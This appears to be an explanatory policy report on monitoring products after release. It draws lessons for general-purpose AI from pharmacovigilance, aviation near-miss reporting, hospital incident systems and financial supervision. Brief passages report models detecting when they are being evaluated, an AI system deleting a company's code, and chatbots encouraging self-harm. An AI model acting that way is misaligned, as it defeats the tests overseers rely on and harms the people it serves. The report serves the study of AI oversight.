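# Monitoring products after release: what drug safety, aviation, hospitals and finance offer the governance of general-purpose AI

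## Why products are monitored after release, and how four industries do it

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about a product's use and effects after its release. Drug regulators, aviation authorities, hospitals and financial supervisors all do it, because testing before release misses some harms. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem, but the older industries have had longer to develop methods and a shared vocabulary for monitoring. A single AI model can write code, rank job applicants and answer questions about medication, for users its developer never meets. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that companies, agencies and researchers agree on the need for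 monitoring but still lack settled methods and even a common vocabulary.

### What tests before release miss

Before approval, a company tests a new medicine in a fairly small group of carefully selected patients, under close supervision and for a limited time. After approval, many more people take it, for longer and alongside other medicines. Some side effects emerge only then, according to *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

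Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across all new medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 and generally stayed below 900 from 2017.

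A trial in which no patient suffers a particular harm limits how common that harm is likely to be, but does not rule it out. Suppose the harm strikes each patient independently with probability p. The chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no case. For large n, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers the harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the medicine, a thousand of them could suffer a harm that the trial never showed.

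A trial of 1,787 people could miss a harm that affects up to about 1 in 600 users, and a trial of 333 people could miss one that affects up to about 1 in 111. Slow harms are even easier to miss. An international guideline of 1994 recommends that companies study a medicine intended for long-term use in at least 1,000 people overall, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. A harm that appears only after a year could affect 3 in every 100 users and still go unseen in a group of 100 people. Some medicines do not reach even these numbers. Bouwman and colleagues examined 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use and could confirm that 83 met the six-month recommendation, though the public documents gave no six-month figure for 57 of the others.

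The rule is also of little help with harms that are rare to begin with. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug suspected of causing liver failure. Six thousand patients take it for six months, or 3,000 person-years in total, and none develops the condition. The rule then gives a ceiling of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure occurs in the general population at 1 per 100,000, the trial has ruled out only an increase of a hundredfold or more. The reliability of a zero count also depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked for cases, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers to check this.

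Later experience supports the arithmetic. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported on a study of 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had at least one new safety event. These events comprised three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. Most of these drugs stayed on sale, so monitoring mainly produced better instructions for using them.

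AI developers can run a million test prompts automatically, and if none failed, the rule would put the ceiling on the failure rate at 3 in a million. A service that answers 100 million daily prompts could still fail 300 times a day. The larger problem is that the rule assumes the tests resemble later use. Rao and colleagues point out that developers test mostly in controlled settings, that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Use also changes, and combining a model with other tools can expand what it does in unpredictable ways, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Developers can also alter a model the week after its release, unlike a tablet, whose composition stays fixed after approval.

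### Four monitoring regimes

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. It works from adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. In the EU, anyone can report a suspected side effect to the national authority or the company, and every report goes on to a single database, EudraVigilance (Bahri, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance*, slides from the European Medicines Agency, EMA). Analysts search the database for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve checking. EUPATI, which publishes teaching material on medicines, also counts unexpected benefits as signals. An EMA committee of experts evaluates the signals and may recommend action. In the United States, patients and health professionals report voluntarily,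 while manufacturers are legally required to report. Reports can lead to a new label, a letter to doctors or, rarely, a re-evaluation of the approval, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. Before it began moving to a single platform in 2026, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to animal food. Waiting for others to send reports is called passive surveillance. EMA also carries out active surveillance, searching prescription databases and electronic health records for harms.

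Aviation relies far more on professionals who report on their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, technicians and others, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Many of the reports describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, though laws often define the word more narrowly. NASA, the space agency, collects confidential reports on the FAA's behalf, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). NASA cannot fine pilots, so those who fear a fine have less reason to keep quiet. Flight recorders also supply data automatically. The National Transportation Safety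 Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the FAA can change rules and ground aircraft.

Hospital incident reporting concerns the process of care more than any one product. A nurse who gives the wrong dose, or catches the error in time, files a report with the hospital's safety or risk staff, and some countries also collect these reports nationally. The form typically records what happened, where, and how badly it affected the patient. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also identified some. Since the hospital controls its own procedures, it can act directly by changing a checklist or storing two similar drugs apart. Stein and colleagues conclude that reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it.

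Financial supervision starts with what the firm reports. A bank sends its supervisor a periodic return, a standard set of figures or assessments submitted on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The return covers matters such as capital, loans and losses. The supervisor compares returns across banks and over time, sends inspectors, and can order a bank to hold more capital, stop it from taking on certain business or withdraw its licence. Some of the data concern service rather than solvency. Stein and colleagues mention that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors how reliably payment firms such as Visa stay available.

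| Regime | Who reports | To whom | What the regime collects | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacovigilance | Patients, health professionals, companies | Drug regulators, directly or through the company | Suspected side effects; health and prescription records | The regulator, on labels and approvals; the company |
| Aviation safety | Pilots, controllers, technicians, airlines | The regulator, NASA or the accident investigator | Near misses, accidents, flight data | The regulator, by rules and orders; airlines and manufacturers |
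| Hospital incident reporting | Mostly staff, sometimes patients and families | The hospital; in some countries a national body | Errors, near misses, harm to patients | The hospital, on its own procedures |
| Financial supervision | The supervised firm | The financial supervisor | Periodic returns, inspection findings | The supervisor, on capital, business and licences |

### Who can see what in the AI supply chain

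A general-purpose AI model is one that many users can apply to many tasks, and it usually reaches them through several parties. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the application provider builds the product that people use. One company may do all three, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Different companies can also fill these roles. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts for other firms to build on. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) also counts the people an application affects among those involved, including some who never use it.

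Suppose a recruiter uses an AI application to rank CVs, and the model marks applicants down for certain names. The developer knows how the model did on the developer's own bias tests, but may not know that anyone uses it to rank CVs. The host processes and can count every prompt, but its customers expect confidentiality, and a CV marked down for a name looks much like any other low-ranked CV. The application provider knows what its product is for and may hold the logs. The recruiter sees the rankings at only one employer, so cannot spot a pattern across employers, and the applicant who is harmed sees only a rejection letter.

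According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know a model's failure modes but not its uses, users know the uses but may not know the failure modes, and nobody has complete information. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that each party controls different components of the final system, without necessarily seeing how the others' components behave. Even an employer can be unaware of how its own staff use AI. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of staff using AI services on personal accounts and devices.

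*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the information that the EU's AI Act will require each party to pass on when a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model. The model's provider gives the company technical documentation, the company gives the employer instructions for use, and the employer tells applicants what part the AI played and must be ready to explain a decision. Information about a harm has to go the other way, from the applicant to whoever can change the model, and each step depends on someone recognising that the model was involved.

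Open-weight models are harder to monitor, even through hosts. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy. If the copy runs at a large cloud company, that company still processes the traffic. If people run copies on their own machines, Stein and colleagues observe, the hosts are small and scattered, and collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to monitor use and cannot retract the model. Only indirect signs remain, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, the behaviour of publicly hosted derivatives, and watermarks or fingerprints, which are harder to maintain once the weights are public. These signs can reveal kinds of misuse but not how common the misuse is.

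### Four questions for judging whether a design carries over

The monitoring designs of the older industries depend on conditions that AI may or may not meet. Four questions test for them:

1. Can someone observe the event?
2. Is there a countable unit of use?
3. Can the harm be traced to a particular model version?
4. Can the recipient of the information act on it?

Bird strikes on airliners rarely go unnoticed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Some AI harms are just as easy to notice. When an AI system deletes a company's code, as has happened, the company finds out. But an applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may never learn that the system made a mistake, so monitoring that relies on victims' reports will miss that kind of harm, however good the reporting form is.

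A count of harms means little without knowing how much a product is used, because ten reports could come from a thousand uses or from a hundred million. Data on how much people use a product are called exposure data, and dividing the number of harms by exposure gives a rate. Drug regulators estimate exposure from sales or prescriptions, and airlines log flight hours. AI use can be measured in several ways, including by users, conversations, prompts or completed tasks. These measures give different rates, because an AI agent may send a model hundreds of requests during one task. Hosts already hold many of these counts. Stein and colleagues propose that governments request a set of data points (defined items of information for a regime to collect), including total volume of use.

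AI currently does worst at tracing a harm to a version, at least for outsiders. A medicine has a batch number and an aircraft has a serial number. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that all nine attach version labels, but none lets an outsider verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. Seven of the companies had a comparable consumer chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version was serving it, so a person who reports a harmful answer cannot say which version produced it.

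The obstacle to tracing seems to be current practice. Abraham and Bucknall had a single rater score public documents and standard access, so companies may well keep exact records internally, and a regulator with the power to demand those records could do the tracing. One hosting company, Replicate, already gives every deployed model an identifier computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. Open-weight models have an advantage here because anyone who keeps the downloaded file can establish exactly which model it is.

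In each of the four older regimes, someone has the power to act on a report, though who that is varies. When a report about a hosted AI model reaches the developer or host, they can add a safeguard, return to an earlier version or close an account. A regulator that receives the same report needs legal authority over the developer or the host. If the model's weights have been published, the developer can correct the next release and warn users about the current one, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

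## Case reports of suspected harm: drug side effects and public AI incident databases

A case report is an account of one suspected harm. Drug regulators hold millions of these reports and have methods for finding patterns in them. Public databases of AI incidents also collect accounts of single events, but most of these come from the news, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

### How a drug report travels

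In Britain, a three-month-old boy developed severe constipation while taking Gaviscon Infant, a remedy for reflux. Patient.info's *What is the Med Safety Week Yellow Card scheme* describes the case as a new side effect and an example of why reports matter. Patients and health professionals use the Yellow Card form to tell the British regulator, the MHRA, about suspected reactions. Parents can report a suspected reaction on behalf of a child without proof, according to YCC Scotland's *Patient Yellow Card 2018* (2020). EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) gives similar advice for the EU and encourages reports even of side effects already listed in the package leaflet.

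A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Pharma Now's *GVP Module VI* explains how EU rules apply this minimum. A rumour that some medicine upsets babies' stomachs is not a valid report, because it concerns no particular baby. In the Gaviscon case, the boy, the parent or doctor who reports, the remedy and the constipation would meet the requirements.

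A patient can be "identifiable" without being named. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* tells health professionals to give the patient's sex, age, initials and a local reference number. The doctor can look up the patient by that number, so the regulator can ask about the case without learning whose it is. The reporter must always give a name and full address, according to AWTTC's *Yellow Card reporting for healthcare professionals*, so that the regulator can ask follow-up questions.

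Coders then translate the reports into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share. If one parent writes that a baby is "bunged up" and another that he hasn't filled a nappy for days, both descriptions get the same term. The reports also follow a common electronic format, E2B, which the FDA uses for its own database. According to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*, the current version of the format has been mandatory since June 2022.

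The names of medicines are harder to standardise than the names of symptoms. The Center for Biosimilars' *Could Biosimilar Suffixes Stand in the Way of Pharmacovigilance* cites researchers who found that a drug in the FDA's database may appear under an average of 16 names. A side effect of an active ingredient can then look like a side effect of just one brand that contains it. The Yellow Card website avoids some of this confusion by listing medicines by active ingredient.

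Analysts also have to remove duplicates. The boy's parents, his doctor and the manufacturer might each send a report, and one sick baby would then be counted three times. Analysts look for records that match on age, sex, medicine, reaction and dates, which is hard when reporters leave fields blank.

Finally, assessors consider whether the medicine caused the reaction. They check whether the constipation started after the first dose, whether it cleared up when the parents stopped the remedy and returned if they tried it again, and whether they had changed his milk the same week. The reporter doesn't have to answer these questions. According to FDA slides, the disease being treated or another drug may have caused the event, and nobody has verified the information in a report. A guide to the American database, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025), explains that reviewers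 combine reports with other data, first to detect a signal and then to judge whether the drug is responsible.

### What the American database holds in 2026

FAERS, the FDA's database of reports on drugs and biological products, is among the largest of its kind. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a public platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that FAERS remains the underlying database and that companies' reporting duties have not changed. The firm also expects easier access to lead more outsiders to misread the report counts.

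Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, downloaded the platform's totals on the day it launched. It held 32.8 million reports, 8.8% of which involved a death. Consumers had sent 48% of the reports and health professionals 49%, though the second figure appears to include reports from manufacturers. Patient age was missing from 38.5% of reports and sex from 12.4%.

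The yearly total of reports rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to almost 2.4 million in 2022, which openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* attributes mainly to better reporting. Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Reports from British health professionals doubled between 2009 and 2017, but those from family doctors, pharmacists and hospital doctors dropped in 2018, and the MHRA appealed to these groups in *Yellow Card* to start reporting again.

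### Finding a signal by comparing reports with reports

Nobody can read 32.8 million reports, so analysts search for pairs of drug and reaction that appear together more often than expected. FAERS has no reliable count of how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate the rate of a reaction among them. They instead compare one drug's reports with those on all other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. Its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR.

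Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reports on drug X name a certain event, against 500 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs:

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (500/100,000) = 0.02/0.005 = 4

The event accounts for 2% of the reports on drug X and 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs. If X were like the other drugs, analysts would expect 5 such reports, but they have 20.

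A PRR of 4 does not mean that people who take X are four times as likely to suffer the event, because the calculation leaves out how many people took X. The same reports would give a PRR of 4 whether ten thousand people had taken it or ten million. The PRR also depends on reports of X's other side effects. If a change in formula halved those reports, from 980 to 490, the PRR would rise to nearly 8 with no additional cases of the event.

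Publicity distorts the ratio in either direction. Suppose a television programme about the event prompts 30 more users of X to report cases they would not otherwise have reported. Now 50 of 1,030 reports on X name the event, and the PRR jumps to 9.7, although X is as safe as before. If the programme is instead about rashes and brings in 1,000 reports of rash from users of X, the original 20 cases become a smaller share of the total and the PRR falls to 2, which could hide a real signal.

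Results for tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, show how much interpretation a high PRR needs. *Adverse drug events associated with tiotropium* lists 1,909 FAERS reports of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as an adverse event, with a PRR of 18. But tiotropium treats that disease, so many of the patients already had it. Cancer of the epiglottis has a PRR of 64, based on only three reports. The highest PRR, 792, is for "incorrect route of drug administration", with 23,258 reports. Tiotropium can come in capsules that patients load into an inhaler, and swallowing a capsule is an error of this kind. That signal is useful, but the remedy is a clearer label or a better inhaler, because the error has little to do with the drug's chemistry.

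### Most reactions never reach the regulator

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir estimated what share of drug reactions these systems miss. They gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions, for instance in hospitals, and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

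More serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but not in every setting. In five general practice studies, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, against 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of the more serious ones went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets and many patients die. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% reached the national monitoring programme, although doctors could hardly have missed a reaction this severe. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to what professionals know and think about reporting.

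Multiplying the number of reports by a single factor does not reliably correct for under-reporting. If 6% of reactions reach the regulator, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports, but the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's studies alone would give multipliers from about 6 to 50. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions*, matched Yellow Cards against English hospital statistics for twenty kinds of reaction. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes, depending on the reaction. The figures above 100% suggest that the hospital records missed cases too.

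Under-reporting affects disproportionality analysis less than it affects a plain count. If 94% of cases of every reaction to every drug went unreported, all four cells of the table would shrink by the same proportion and the PRR would not change. But the PRR can be distorted if people report some drugs or reactions more readily than others, and Barrow and colleagues' results suggest that they do.

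### AI incident databases begin with the news

Three public databases come closest to FAERS for AI. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from anyone, mostly news articles, which editors then approve. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media.

Public AI incident databases differ in what they include. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared their definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AIID covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, if they have become public. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm, including violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure, but its monitor also tracks "hazards".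 A trend in one database therefore can't be checked directly against a trend in another.

The AIID's editors handle duplicates by treating an incident as one event and attaching every article about it as a separate report. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey. According to one article's headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another's, 24 were sent to hospital. The AIID files both articles under the same incident. The editors match articles to incidents by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) worked with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, nearly five per incident, and trained language models to suggest the match. The models were considerably better at ranking the right incident when they had the full description as well as the title.

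Counting is harder when one "incident" can cover any number of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024, both individual suicides. For 2025 they found twelve, which a language model estimated to include between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Only six of the twelve concerned individuals. Three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. The number of incidents rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms at least five thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more often chatbots failed people in 2025.

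Relying on news reports also skews AI incident databases towards harms that journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. They are more likely to include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian than a model quietly marking down an applicant's CV. FAERS misses most drug reactions too, but patients, doctors and companies can report even an ordinary rash without any press coverage.

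### The OECD's framework beside a drug report

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, meant as a benchmark for any country or industry. It would make reports more uniform, as E2B did for medicines, though its fields serve different purposes from E2B's. Sidhu and colleagues describe the framework's main parts, which the table lists beside the corresponding parts of a drug report.

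| Field | Drug report | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Person harmed | One identifiable patient, with age and sex | Affected groups, such as children, trade unions or businesses |
| Product | The suspected medicine, and others the patient took | The system's context of use, its autonomy, and other AI systems involved |
| Event | A reaction, coded in MedDRA | Type of harm, such as physical, environmental or financial, and its severity |
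| Time | When the reaction began | A timeline of the incident |
| Cause | A suspicion; assessors judge later | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures of data, model or system |

The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is that the OECD framework has room for a diagnosis at the start, including whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the wider system. An engineer at the developer might know this, but a member of the public could not. A parent can fill in a Yellow Card without knowing how Gaviscon works. The causal fields will help an investigator who has already studied the incident, but regulators who want reports from ordinary users would do better to make them optional.

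The European Commission's template for serious incidents involving high-risk AI is closer to a drug report. Sidhu and colleagues found that it has fields for a serial or batch number and for software versions, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. By contrast, a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds technical documents such as model cards.

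The OECD's broad categories of people suit some AI harms. A pharmacist can nearly always identify the patient who took a tablet, but a chatbot's false story about a strike may harm a trade union and its members rather than any single person. Harm to broad categories of people is harder to count, however, and there is no agreement on whether a flaw that affects a thousand people is one incident or a thousand.

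The coding of AI incidents is also unsettled. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, some organised by cause and some by type of harm, but editors have not applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst who wanted a PRR for "chatbot encourages self-harm" would first have to read and code the entries. The AIID held only about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, so many comparisons would be based on a few cases, like the three epiglottic cancers in the tiotropium study.

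### Can an incident database reveal a trend?

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check the AIID's news-based record against compulsory reports. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated these reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and asked whether the AIID would lead to the same conclusions.

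The researchers borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance. A type of incident may be absent, rare, expanding rapidly, persistently common, common but under control, or rare and under control. They applied the same statistical rules to each record and assigned a phase to each of 85 overlapping months.

The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3% of the months. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, given how often each phase appeared. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is close to chance. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months, in case the news was late, did not produce a significant match.

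The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while no month was classed as "absent" based on California's record. A search for dates on which each series changed level found three in the AIID and five in the California data, and only two coincided. One of the changes that did not appear in the AIID was in early 2020, probably when the pandemic interrupted testing.

Some of the disagreement between the AIID and California's data arises because they cover different incidents. California's data cover collisions involving test vehicles in one state, many of them too minor for newspapers to report. The AIID's series also included incidents elsewhere, some of them involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, a government without compulsory reporting would have had to rely on the AIID alone, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most months.

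Abraham and colleagues then used their knowledge of the industry to interpret the AIID's articles. They excluded articles about Teslas, focused on California, and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. Two of these events matched important turning points in the official data. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the history of driverless cars and chose the events themselves. A fairer test would be to give the articles to an independent panel that had not seen the official data.

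Between December 2020 and November 2024, incidents in the AIID stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.274), so it isn't good evidence that the cars became safer. Without the mileage data, though, no one could have checked whether the incident rate had changed.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, have no official record of use, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for tool popularity and public attention, they dated the start of a lasting rise to March 2022, though the raw count surged only in 2023. The date held when they changed their statistical settings. But GitHub stars show how many programmers bookmarked a tool, which may be a poor measure of how many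 people used it to make a fake.

### AI medical devices in a drug-style system

AI-based medical devices already fall under a reporting system much like the one for drugs. The FDA's MAUDE database holds reports from users, doctors and manufacturers about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA planned to move it to AEMS by the end of May 2026, which would extend the public record back to 1986 instead of covering only the last decade. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old name.

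These categories work well for a pump that stops or a wire that breaks. They work less well for software that, for example, misses more strokes on women's brain scans than on men's. The software is running as built, so a hospital may see no malfunction to report. A doctor who discovers a missed stroke may attribute it to a difficult scan or to her own mistake in trusting the software. Even if she reports it, a collection of such reports doesn't show how many strokes the software caught, or how many it would have caught in men.

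The hospital could find the problem by comparing the software's answers with the final diagnosis for every patient. This method, called active surveillance, is possible because a stroke detector is used for one task and someone eventually learns the right answer. People use a general-purpose chatbot for many tasks and often never learn whether its answers were right. Case reports may then be the only evidence that a harm exists, even if they are poor evidence of how common it is.

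Case reports catch problems that automatic systems overlook. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were mostly operational problems. The share reported by people is probably higher for harms that occur after the user closes the chat window.

### Which fields would work for general-purpose AI

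In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those for medicines, transport and other risky products. They would start by requiring reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and inviting voluntary reports of lesser harms. The system's designers would have to decide which events to report, what information to collect, who reports and when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues argue that overly broad requirements would discourage people from reporting or overwhelm the regulator with poor data.

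The voluntary part would have the same weaknesses as the Yellow Card, including under-reporting and sensitivity to publicity, but it would still help regulators discover kinds of harm they hadn't thought of. The minimum required for a drug report is a good starting point because it's short. The person harmed, the reporter and the event carry over to AI, though the person may have to become a group and the event needs an agreed dictionary. A worried parent could complete these fields for a chatbot as easily as for a reflux remedy. A contactable reporter matters even more for AI, because a regulator with only a news article can't ask what the user typed.

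The product field is inadequate in its present form because a name like "deepseek-chat" can refer to different releases in March and June, whereas "Gaviscon Infant" refers to much the same product in both months. Suppose one model name covers ten releases, with 100 reports on each. Self-harm is the subject of 10 of the 100 reports on one faulty release and 5 of the 900 reports on the other nine. If 0.5% of reports on other models concern self-harm, the PRR is 20 for the faulty release but only 3 for the name as a whole. An analyst who can't separate the releases sees a modest signal and can't tell which change caused it.

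Users seldom know which version of a model answered them, but an identifier similar to the Yellow Card's local reference number could help. A user could report the time and an identifier for the conversation, and the company that holds the records could look up the exact version, the hidden instructions the application provider had added, and any tools the model used. The regulator wouldn't need to know who the user was, but it would need the power to make the company answer, and the company would have to keep the records long enough. For a model running on someone's own computer, the user would have to supply the details of the model file.

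A report on a chatbot should also include the output and the conversation that led to it. A summary such as "It gave dangerous advice" is too vague, because the output may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Including the conversation makes the report more private than most drug reports. A conversation about suicide may identify the user even after the company has removed the name, so the regulator could not simply publish the report in real time, as the FDA now does with its reports.

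Causality assessment changes the most between drugs and AI. Doctors are reluctant to give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, whereas engineers can send a suspect prompt to a model thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may produce one harmful answer and many harmless ones. If a fault appears in 1 of every 200 answers, an engineer who repeats the prompt 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 600 runs without a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200.

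A company that replies "we could not reproduce the problem" tells the regulator very little unless it adds how many times it tried, on which version and with what settings. Those details belong in the follow-up to the report. If the company has withdrawn the version and kept no copy, nobody can repeat the test, and the original output may be all that is left to assess.

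## Confidential reports of errors and near misses: aviation and hospitals

Case reports usually begin with someone who has suffered harm. Pilots, train drivers and nurses also know of many events that nearly caused harm, but their own mistakes often contributed, and they could lose a licence or a job by admitting to one. To encourage such reports, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps reporters' names secret and protects reporters from some penalties. Railways and hospitals have tried similar schemes with mixed results. In 2026, several AI developers published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour.

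### The case for near misses

An incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514, which killed 92 people two months later. United shared what it learned only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in the history of the reporting system.

Reynard, who directed ASRS, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* why investigators need to learn from more than accidents. Accidents are rare, the pilots often die in them, and survivors may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. Near misses are far more common, the crew lives to describe them, and usually nobody has a reason to sue. The crew can also explain why something happened. Radar can show that an aircraft left its assigned altitude, but only the pilot knows that she misheard the controller.

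The argument for collecting reports of near misses assumes that near misses and accidents have similar causes. A misleading chart that leads one pilot to fly close to a hill could lead the next to crash into it. Such reports would be less useful against a hidden crack in a wing, which may give the crew no warning before the wing fails.

### How a report travels through NASA

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, first tried to collect these reports itself in May 1975. It promised not to use them against the people who sent them and offered to waive some penalties, but pilots and others were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

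Suppose a pilot flies a holding pattern in the wrong direction because her chart disagrees with the controller's. She describes the event on NASA's form, online or on paper, and puts her name and address on a detachable section called the identification strip. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days.

The analysts first check whether the report falls outside the scheme. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. Reynard adds that NASA leaves the reporter's name on these reports and tells the reporter what it has done.

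If the report reveals a current hazard, NASA sends an alert, without the pilot's name, to an organisation that can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned such a disagreement between charts, and an FAA office replied that it expected to correct them by 5 October. Another alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked a closed area. NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, but it can't order anyone to act on them.

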